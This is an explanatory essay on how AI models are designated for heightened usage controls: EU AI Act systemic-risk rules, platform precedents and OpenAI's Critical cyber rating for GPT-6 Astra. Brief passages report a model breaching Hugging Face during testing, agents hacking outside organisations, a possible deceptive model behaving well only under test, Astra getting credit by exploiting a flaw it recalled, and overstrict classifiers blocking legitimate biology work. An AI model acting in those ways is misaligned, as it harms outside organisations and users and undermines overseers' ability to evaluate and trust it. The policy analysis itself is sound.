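# Deciding which AI models need heightened usage controls, and when to lift them

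## What placing an AI model under heightened controls means

Heightened usage controls are conditions on who may use an AI model, for what purposes and under what monitoring, beyond those that apply to ordinary models. The question of whether to impose them usually arises just before a company releases a new model to customers. Somebody must decide whether everyone may use it, only some people, or nobody yet, and what evidence is good enough to settle that. A decision to place a named model in a category with stricter duties is called a designation, and a decision to remove it from that category is called a de-designation.

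Different bodies decide which models need heightened controls. Developers rate their own models, as OpenAI did when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for its hacking ability. Legislators write thresholds into law. The EU, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Governments also intervene case by case, and in June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to suspend two of its Claude models for all users. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) judge self-rating fast but unverified, and statutory thresholds authoritative but slow and coarse. They would prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, to certify each model against published tests.

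### The ladder of controls

The mildest control is logging with misuse monitoring. The developer stores prompts and answers for a time and runs automated systems over them to detect abuse. Storage matters because a careful attacker spreads a job over many sessions and accounts, so that no single request looks alarming. Anthropic stores this data for at least 30 days for the models on *Covered Models*, its public list of designated models. Logging reduces users' confidentiality, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many firms in regulated industries found it difficult to use a model whose developer keeps their data. The company's remedy is a system in which the logs sit in the customer's own cloud account and the customer's staff review the alerts.

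Developers can also make a model's classifiers stricter. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks the ones that look dangerous. A stricter one blocks more requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin". For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic set a much wider margin than for any earlier model. At launch, the classifier blocked almost every biology question and sent it to a weaker model. An August update cut those diversions by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which left the model unusable for professional drug development.

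*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside testing firm, scored Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions at 93 percent when a weaker model answered the blocked questions, and at 56 percent when every block counted as a failure. A safeguard hurts users more if they cannot tell that it has intervened. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop other frontier models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised after a backlash and made them visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms as it refined the classifiers.

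Identity checks focus on who is making a request rather than on the request itself. They are modelled on banking, where firms must know who their customers are and what they want the service for. BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, describes how an AI company could do the same by asking customers for an identity document and their intended use, building a risk profile, and reporting suspicious activity to the police. The checks take time and money, and they keep some people and small businesses out. They also link everything a person types to their legal name, which is serious when people confide in chatbots.

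Trusted access gives users who pass such checks abilities that other users do not get. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels. Suppose a security engineer wants working attack code for a published software flaw, to confirm that a repair holds. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the code but declines to run it against a live target. A separate version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, will also run it, and OpenAI reserves this version for specialised users under stronger verification. OpenAI mainly trained the Cyber version to refuse less, not to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the programme as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the sensitive abilities.

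Heightened controls restrict everyone who has a good reason to use the model but no credentials. They can also shut out whole countries. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Under staged release, a developer gives the model to a small group first and expands access as evidence comes in. This delays access for everyone else, including people whose work has nothing to do with the danger. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users. It chose to release the model with a crude, strict classifier instead of launching later.

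Suspension is the most severe control. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, warns that a shutdown can break the products that customers have built on a model, and in some industries could lead to deaths. The harm grows the longer a model has been in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had come to depend on them. The framework includes many steps between a strict filter and a shutdown, such as caps on the number of prompts, limits on the use of outside tools, and an exemption list that keeps emergency services connected while others lose access.

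The order of the ladder is therefore only approximate. Developers combine the controls, and often filter requests more lightly when they check the user more thoroughly. All the controls also require the developer, or a cloud company working with it, to run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy, and nobody can monitor, throttle or withdraw it.

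### Controls on use and duties on developers

Much AI regulation requires developers to test their models, secure them, report incidents and file documents. Toh and Jain point out that developers' own safety frameworks and the main legal thresholds have dealt with duties of this kind and mostly left open who may have the resulting capability. A developer could meet every testing duty and then sell the model to anyone. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a registry that would put duties on developers without limiting who may use their models. Developers would report a model's size, training data, test results and monitoring methods to the government before deployment, but would not need a licence.

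Distinguishing testing duties from controls on use matters for fairness as well as clarity. A testing duty burdens the developer, who knows about it and can argue against it, while a control on use also burdens users such as biologists and security engineers, who usually have no part in the decision. The two are still connected, since testing duties and incident reports produce much of the evidence that could justify a control.

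### Three ways to draw the line, and two ways to get it wrong

Any rule for choosing which models to control can put a harmless model under control, with all the drawbacks above and no gain in safety, or miss a dangerous one. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Only a better measure reduces both, and developing one takes time. For example, Anthropic spent weeks rewriting the rules behind its biology classifier and retraining it before it could let more harmless questions through while still stopping the dangerous ones.

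A proxy threshold uses a measurable quantity in place of the risk itself, usually training compute, the amount of calculation used to train the model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that a regulator can verify training compute and that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so know early whether the rule will apply. But compute is an indirect measure of risk, because it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

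Thresholds based on computing power can cover too much or too little. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its processing speed, and officials had to keep raising the figure because ordinary commercial machines soon reached it. Thresholds can also miss capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier ability below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further), reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers instead of when it learns. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored computing clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless.

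Lowering the compute threshold is a poor fix. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the computing needs of several harmful campaigns with those of common business and academic work, and found that a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt much of that work. *Beyond Training* argues that compute remains useful as a first screen, which seems about right. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine, but it isn't enough to decide what to do about them.

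Under a capability threshold, controls apply once a model reaches a specified level of dangerous ability, or once the developer cannot show that it falls short. This is closer to the real concern, and the threshold remains relevant when training becomes more efficient. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and the tests are imperfect. They can miss an ability that appears only after release, when users connect the model to new tools, and a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A threshold may also trigger controls on a model whose marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can do anyway, is small because other available tools already provide the same ability.

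A factor test can account for marginal risk because the decision-maker weighs several considerations together instead of relying on a fixed score. The EU's law lists seven criteria for models below its compute threshold, including benchmark results and the number of users. Anthropic has proposed a shorter list for judging jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Its four factors are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it requires, and how easily others could find it.

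A factor test gains accuracy but loses predictability. Two officials with the same file can reach opposite answers, and the weighing can make it hard to see that a model was wrongly controlled or wrongly left alone. Toh and Jain limit that discretion by rating a model on capability, autonomy, field of use, and declared purpose and safety record, then letting the highest rating decide. Their rule is harder to dispute, but it leans towards over-control because one bad score outweighs any number of good ones.

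### What exactly the decision covers

Anyone testing whether a model needs heightened controls must first specify whether they are assessing the base model alone or the model together with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that these two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The two deserve the same treatment if the test covers only the base model, but their risks differ if it includes the safeguards. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, took the first approach and counted a model as dangerous in principle even if its developer released it with safeguards.

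Testing a model without its safeguards measures a product the public cannot use. If the safeguards are left on, the results may no longer hold once the developer adjusts the safeguards, which it can do at any time.

Anthropic designated three versions of Fable by name: Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in August and Fable 5.2 in November. McKernon and colleagues would instead group models into families and let developers maintain entries only for the most capable members. This would reduce paperwork but risk overlooking an unusual model in the family.

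Derivatives, or modified copies of a model, are even harder to handle. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. A favourable evaluation of the original model provides little evidence about the safety of such a copy. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to cover derivatives by including fine-tuned versions above a set level of compute and cost, but a $200 modification would have fallen far below that level.

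A model can become more dangerous even when its weights don't change. In a hypothetical case in *Deployment Corrections*, a company raises the hourly limit on prompts. Autonomous agents built on the model, which used to stall after a few minutes, become practical, and criminals use them for espionage. For reasons like this, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes systems, not only models, central to its definition of frontier AI.

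### The stages of a designation

A complete designation has seven stages:

1. Screening: a cheap measure such as compute picks out the models that need a closer look.
2. Notice: the decision-maker tells the developer which model is under review and why, early enough for a reply.
3. Evidence: the developer, outside testers and government bodies supply test results, incident records and information on safeguards.
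4. Decision: the decision-maker names the model or version, gives reasons and sets the controls.
5. Challenge: the developer, or users who lose access, contest the decision before the same body or a court.
6. Review: the decision-maker looks again, on a fixed date or when something changes.
7. Exit: the decision-maker relaxes the controls or removes the model from the category. An off-ramp is a set of steps by which a company can bring this about, or avoid designation in the first place.

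In practice, the later stages are less developed. Anthropic's list of covered models gives dates and conditions and offers a form for requesting relief from data retention, but it includes no way to contest a designation and no test for ending one. Fable 5 was still on the list in November, along with two successors.

Some definitions specify when a model leaves the category. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a system as frontier only while it is no more than a year behind the best, so models drop out as they age. This is convenient, but a model that can help build a weapon can still do so after better models appear. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses a category for poorly understood models, which they would leave once regulators understood their risks well enough, though someone would still have to decide when that had happened.

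Two older US systems have worked through all of these stages. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could endanger the wider economy. Drug scheduling places a substance in one of the five control categories of the Controlled Substances Act. In both systems, officials single out a specific company or substance based on a prediction of harm. The people affected have challenged these decisions through hearings, lawsuits and petitions, leaving a long record of how well the decisions withstand challenge. Like an AI regulator, the FSOC deals with a few large companies that can restructure to escape the category. Scheduling is closer to trusted access, because it covers substances with both medical uses and potential for abuse, and it lets registered professionals handle what the public may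 not. Neither comparison is exact, partly because a developer may update a model several times a year, while a scheduled molecule stays the same.

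## The EU's systemic-risk models

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts the most capable general-purpose models in a separate category for models with "systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Developers of all general-purpose models have had some basic duties since August 2025, and developers of systemic-risk models have more. The European Commission, the EU's executive, administers the category through its AI Office.

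EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation called the Digital Omnibus. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) makes 43 changes to the Act. They include postponing the rules for "high-risk" systems, a separate category based on what a system does, such as screening job applicants. They don't change the definition of systemic-risk models (Article 51), the procedure (Article 52) or the criteria for designation (Annex XIII).

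### The capability test and the compute presumption

The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 does not specify which benchmarks to use or what score a model must reach.

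Because that test is hard to apply, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. The classification then applies automatically unless the developer rebuts the presumption.

The capability test compares a model with the most advanced ones, so its standard rises whenever a better model appears, while the compute figure stays the same until somebody changes it. A model that was among the best in 2024 may now be far behind and still count as a systemic-risk model because of the amount of computation used to train it. Article 51 therefore requires the Commission to update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if either asks for more time.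 A European Commission question-and-answer page mentions two options, changing the figure or adding further thresholds. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

### One model's training compute

Training compute is, by a common rule of thumb, about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

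The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released with public weights in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The result is almost four times the threshold. By the same rule, training passed 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. A developer with a similar plan would know before starting that its model would qualify. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, would need about 6.6 × 10^24 operations and stay below the threshold.

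### Why the figure is a weak guide to ability

Compute is only a proxy for ability, and developers now have several ways of getting ability more cheaply, or of adding it after training.

One is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Suppose a student with 30 billion parameters trains on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations. If the 405-billion-parameter model generated one trillion of those tokens, that took another 0.8 × 10^24, at two operations per parameter per token. Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, generating synthetic training data counts towards the total. The student's total is still only about 3.5 × 10^24, around a third of the threshold, although it has gained some of the skill of a model trained with nearly four times the threshold. The total would exceed the threshold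 only if it included the teacher's own training.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can improve reasoning far more per operation than further training on text does. The developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts and adjusts the model towards the successful ones. This computation also counts towards the threshold. The best-known example is R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 from its V3 model, largely through reinforcement learning. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests while staying well below the EU threshold.

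The training compute total does not include inference-time compute, the computation a model uses when it answers a request. A model that reasons through 100,000 tokens before it answers uses a hundred times as much computation as one that stops at 1,000, and it often does much better on hard problems. A developer can raise the limit on reasoning tokens after release without adding to the training total.

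Officials knew about the difficulty early. *Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning and efficiency gains were undermining the compute test before the rules took effect, and that the search for other criteria had begun. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, coordinated outside experts on the question between September 2024 and June 2025. JRC (2025) describes the six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds and one on sorting models into categories.

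Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the figure may miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure and catch large models that society barely depends on. Their more basic objection is that the AI Act locates systemic risk in a single advanced model, whereas in finance the term mostly means failures that spread from one institution to another. Several ordinary models that fail in the same way at the same time could do widespread damage, and so could one mediocre model that many public bodies rely on. The Act's definition probably covers neither case, because it requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

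A better compute formula would not resolve that complaint, but the Act has a remedy for each of the threshold's two errors. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. How well the category works depends largely on whether anyone uses these procedures and how the Commission handles them.

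### Notification and rebuttal

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact test, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model qualifies. The duty applies however a model came to have high-impact capabilities, so it should also cover one that matches the leading models using less compute, although the developer would then have no numerical threshold for determining when the two weeks began.

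When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model, although it meets the test, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer carries the burden of proof. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the category. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 further limit what a developer can argue. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer must base its case on the model's capabilities. That works for a model that used a lot of computation but turned out mediocre, or one that newer models have long since overtaken. It seems to leave little room for a developer whose model is highly capable but has strong safeguards.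 On this reading, the EU assesses the base model to classify it, then considers filters and account checks when judging whether the developer is managing the risk properly.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also put a model in the category itself. If it learns of a systemic-risk model that nobody has notified, it may designate it. It may also designate a model that falls outside the high-impact test but has an equivalent effect. For this it uses a factor test. The seven criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* and artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduce, are:

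- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and capability evaluations, including how well the model learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- (f) whether its reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market;
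- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Under criterion (f), the law presumes a high impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This settles only one of the seven criteria. It does not place the model in the category, and the recitals call for an overall assessment. Still, it gives the Commission an easy starting point, because a developer can count its business customers more reliably than anyone can measure a model's dangerous abilities.

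Suppose a small model drafts letters for 12,000 European firms and performs poorly on every test of dangerous ability. Criterion (f), and perhaps (g), would favour designating it as a systemic-risk model, while (a), (c) and (e) would weigh against doing so. Article 51 covers models with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to the most advanced models, which suggests that reach could be enough. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk ties the risk to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues note that this definition also governs how the Commission may use Annex XIII. The developer would therefore have a respectable argument in court against designation.

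The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send an alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must give reasons and describe the relevant facts. The panel cannot designate a model itself, and the Commission does not have to act on an alert.

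The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, so it had no panel to alert it for the first ten months of the regime. The panel's 60 members serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) lists model classification among the panel's subjects.

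### The public list and the six-month wait

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. A drop in the number of users would probably qualify, as might test results showing that ordinary models have caught up. A better version of an argument the Commission has already heard would not qualify. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

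A developer must wait six months before asking for a designated model to be reassessed, and could well have replaced the model by then.

A larger gap is that Article 52 grants reassessment only to models that the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria. If a model was classified because it crossed the compute threshold, its provider can object once, alongside the notification. The article includes no procedure for showing, say, two years later that the model is now unremarkable. The Commission could raise the threshold by delegated act, which would release every model below the new figure, or it might agree to reassess a model informally. Even so, providers of automatically classified models have the weakest right to seek their removal from the category, although those models receive the least individual scrutiny.

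### What the status requires, and what the Commission can order

Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has systemic-risk status, its developer must also evaluate it, test it adversarially (deliberately try to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft (The Star, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation. Most of the relevant developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties.

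These duties apply to developers and do not limit who may use a model. Heightened usage controls follow only if the developer chooses them to reduce risk or the Commission intervenes.

*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a developer comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before requesting risk reduction, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition, even though those measures are harsher, and it isn't limited to systemic-risk models.

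A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is the closest the Act comes to a negotiated exit, but it ends only the enforcement action, and the model keeps its classification. A recital that Springlex reproduces also gives AI developers the protections of Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under that article, an authority must give a company its reasons and, except in urgent cases, at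 least ten working days to respond before it acts.

The Digital Omnibus did not change these powers over models, but it gave the AI Office more power over the systems built on them. When the same company develops both the model and the system, such as a chatbot, the AI Office now supervises the system too, with a few exceptions. It can inspect the company's premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. A developer could therefore face separate proceedings over its model and its chatbot.

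### The record so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Its public pages appear to contain no list of systemic-risk models, and no notice that it has designated one, accepted or rejected a rebuttal, or carried out a reassessment. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the category without naming a model in it. This is fairly weak evidence that none of these steps has been taken, because developers notify the Commission privately and Article 52 does not require it to publish a rebuttal or its answer. Without a list, however, customers and rival developers cannot tell which models the Commission places in the category.

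The AI Office clearly has a working idea of which developers have systemic-risk models. When it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, it asked those developers additional questions about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Before that, it had relied on technical discussions with companies, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". In March 2026, however, an official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*.

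The Act's first serious test may concern models that were not on sale. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, general-purpose models exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the duty to notify can arise as soon as a developer knows that a model will meet the test for systemic risk, which may be before training begins. The Commission might therefore know about a powerful model and still have to argue over whether the Act applies when that model causes harm.

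### How similar designations have fared

No EU court appears to have ruled on a systemic-risk classification under the AI Act. The closest precedents come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Like the AI Act, the DSA combines a numerical threshold with designation by the Commission. A platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, counts as "very large" and must assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

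On 25 April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, based on a count of more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando sued. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the outside sales make it a "platform" under the DSA. It estimated from the outside sellers' share of sales that about 30 million users counted, well under the threshold. It also argued that the rules for counting users were too vague and that the designation treated it unequally and was disproportionate.

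The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the case on 3 September 2025. The judges agreed that Zalando was a platform only for the outside sellers' goods. But Zalando could not tell which users had seen those goods, so the Commission was entitled to count all 83 million. Zalando said it would appeal. An AI developer that wants to rebut a numerical presumption likewise needs records detailed enough to support a different number, and it has to start keeping them before the dispute.

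Amazon challenged the threshold itself. The Commission had designated its online store on the same day as Zalando, and Amazon did not dispute that it had enough users. It argued that the 45 million rule was unlawful because online shops do not create the kind of systemic risks that social networks do. It also argued that the resulting duties violated its freedom to conduct a business, its property rights, its right to equal treatment, its freedom of expression and the confidentiality of its information.

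On 19 November 2025 the General Court rejected all of Amazon's arguments. It accepted that the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to do business, but found the interference justified because lawmakers had wide discretion and had made no obvious mistake in concluding that a very large marketplace could spread illegal products to much of the population. Amazon, too, said it would appeal. The ruling suggests that a challenge to the 10^25 threshold as a crude measure would probably fail, at least while some reasonable link remains between compute and risk. But that link is weaker than the one between a platform's user numbers and its reach, and a developer could also invoke the duty to keep the AI threshold up to date, an argument that Amazon lacked.

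In September 2023, the president of the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish a database of the advertisements on its site until the court decided the case. The vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, reversed that order on 27 March 2024, reasoning that a suspension could delay the law's aims for years and that the public interest outweighed Amazon's. Amazon then had to comply for about 20 months before the judgment. An AI developer in the same position might have retired its model by then.

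The European Commission designated Stripchat, an adult video site, as a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in December 2023. On 27 May 2025, it announced the end of the designation because the site's audience had stayed below 45 million for a full year. Stripchat did not need to win a lawsuit, since the DSA requires the Commission to end a designation in those circumstances. The extra duties lapse four months after the Commission notifies the company, but the company can still be held responsible for earlier violations. On the day it announced the end of the designation, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Stripchat had protected minors while the stricter rules applied.

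Stripchat could exit because a platform's user count can fall. The computation used to train a model never decreases, and further training adds to it. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, a model above 10^25 operations cannot fall below it the way Stripchat fell below the user threshold for a year.

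## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

AI developers also designate their own models, under safety policies they write. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before. It built Astra, set the threshold, ran most of the tests, chose the controls and decided they were good enough for release.

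### The threshold and who applies it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing ways to cause severe harm much easier, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented way to cause such harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

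A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- Equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws at every level of severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

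A "zero-day" is a previously unknown flaw, so called because the software's maker has had no days to repair it. A hardened system has strong defences, often in several layers. The framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong the defences must be, so applying this capability threshold takes a good deal of judgement.

OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI sets that standard, so it also decides the conditions for resuming development.

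OpenAI's staff run the tests, with some help from outside firms. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the results and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Outside experts contribute evidence and advice, but none of the groups that recommend, decide or oversee is independent of OpenAI.

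### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

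OpenAI was already under pressure because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cyber test. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost.

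OpenAI slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. Whether this satisfied the rule to halt development is debatable, because on 7 August OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, and by the time it confirmed the rating it had settled on safeguards it considered sufficient.

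On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching the Critical thresholds, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it designated Astra Critical two weeks later, it still used the two conditions from the April 2025 version. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

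The phrase "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof. Normally, someone who wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. Under a precautionary designation, restrictions begin when tests fail to show that the model is safe enough, and they continue until there is better evidence. This is technically sound, since a model may fail a capability test only because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on what Astra can do.

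The drawback is that nobody can completely rule out an ability, so a strict reading of the phrase could cover almost any strong model. OpenAI has not published how much doubt is enough to trigger controls. Under the EU's compute presumption, the developer also has to prove its case, but it must persuade the European Commission, whereas OpenAI judges its own case.

### Earlier precautionary ratings

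Anthropic used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. ASL-3 combined stronger security against theft of the model with measures to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The threshold was the ability to substantially help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 crossed it, but could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. It applied the protections while it continued testing, and said it might remove or adjust them if it found that the model was below the threshold.

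Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026. The new version relies more on published risk reports and safety plans. It drops Anthropic's promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would hold back a model until fixed safeguards were ready.

In the same month, OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It said it was acting as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI went further with Astra, moving from suspicion to a positive finding after 25 days.

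### The evidence for the rating

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the official fix. It gets five attempts to build an attack, with partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running its own code on the target. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

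OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because Astra had seen some of these flaws in training, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given but still received full credit for building an attack on a different published flaw that it recalled.

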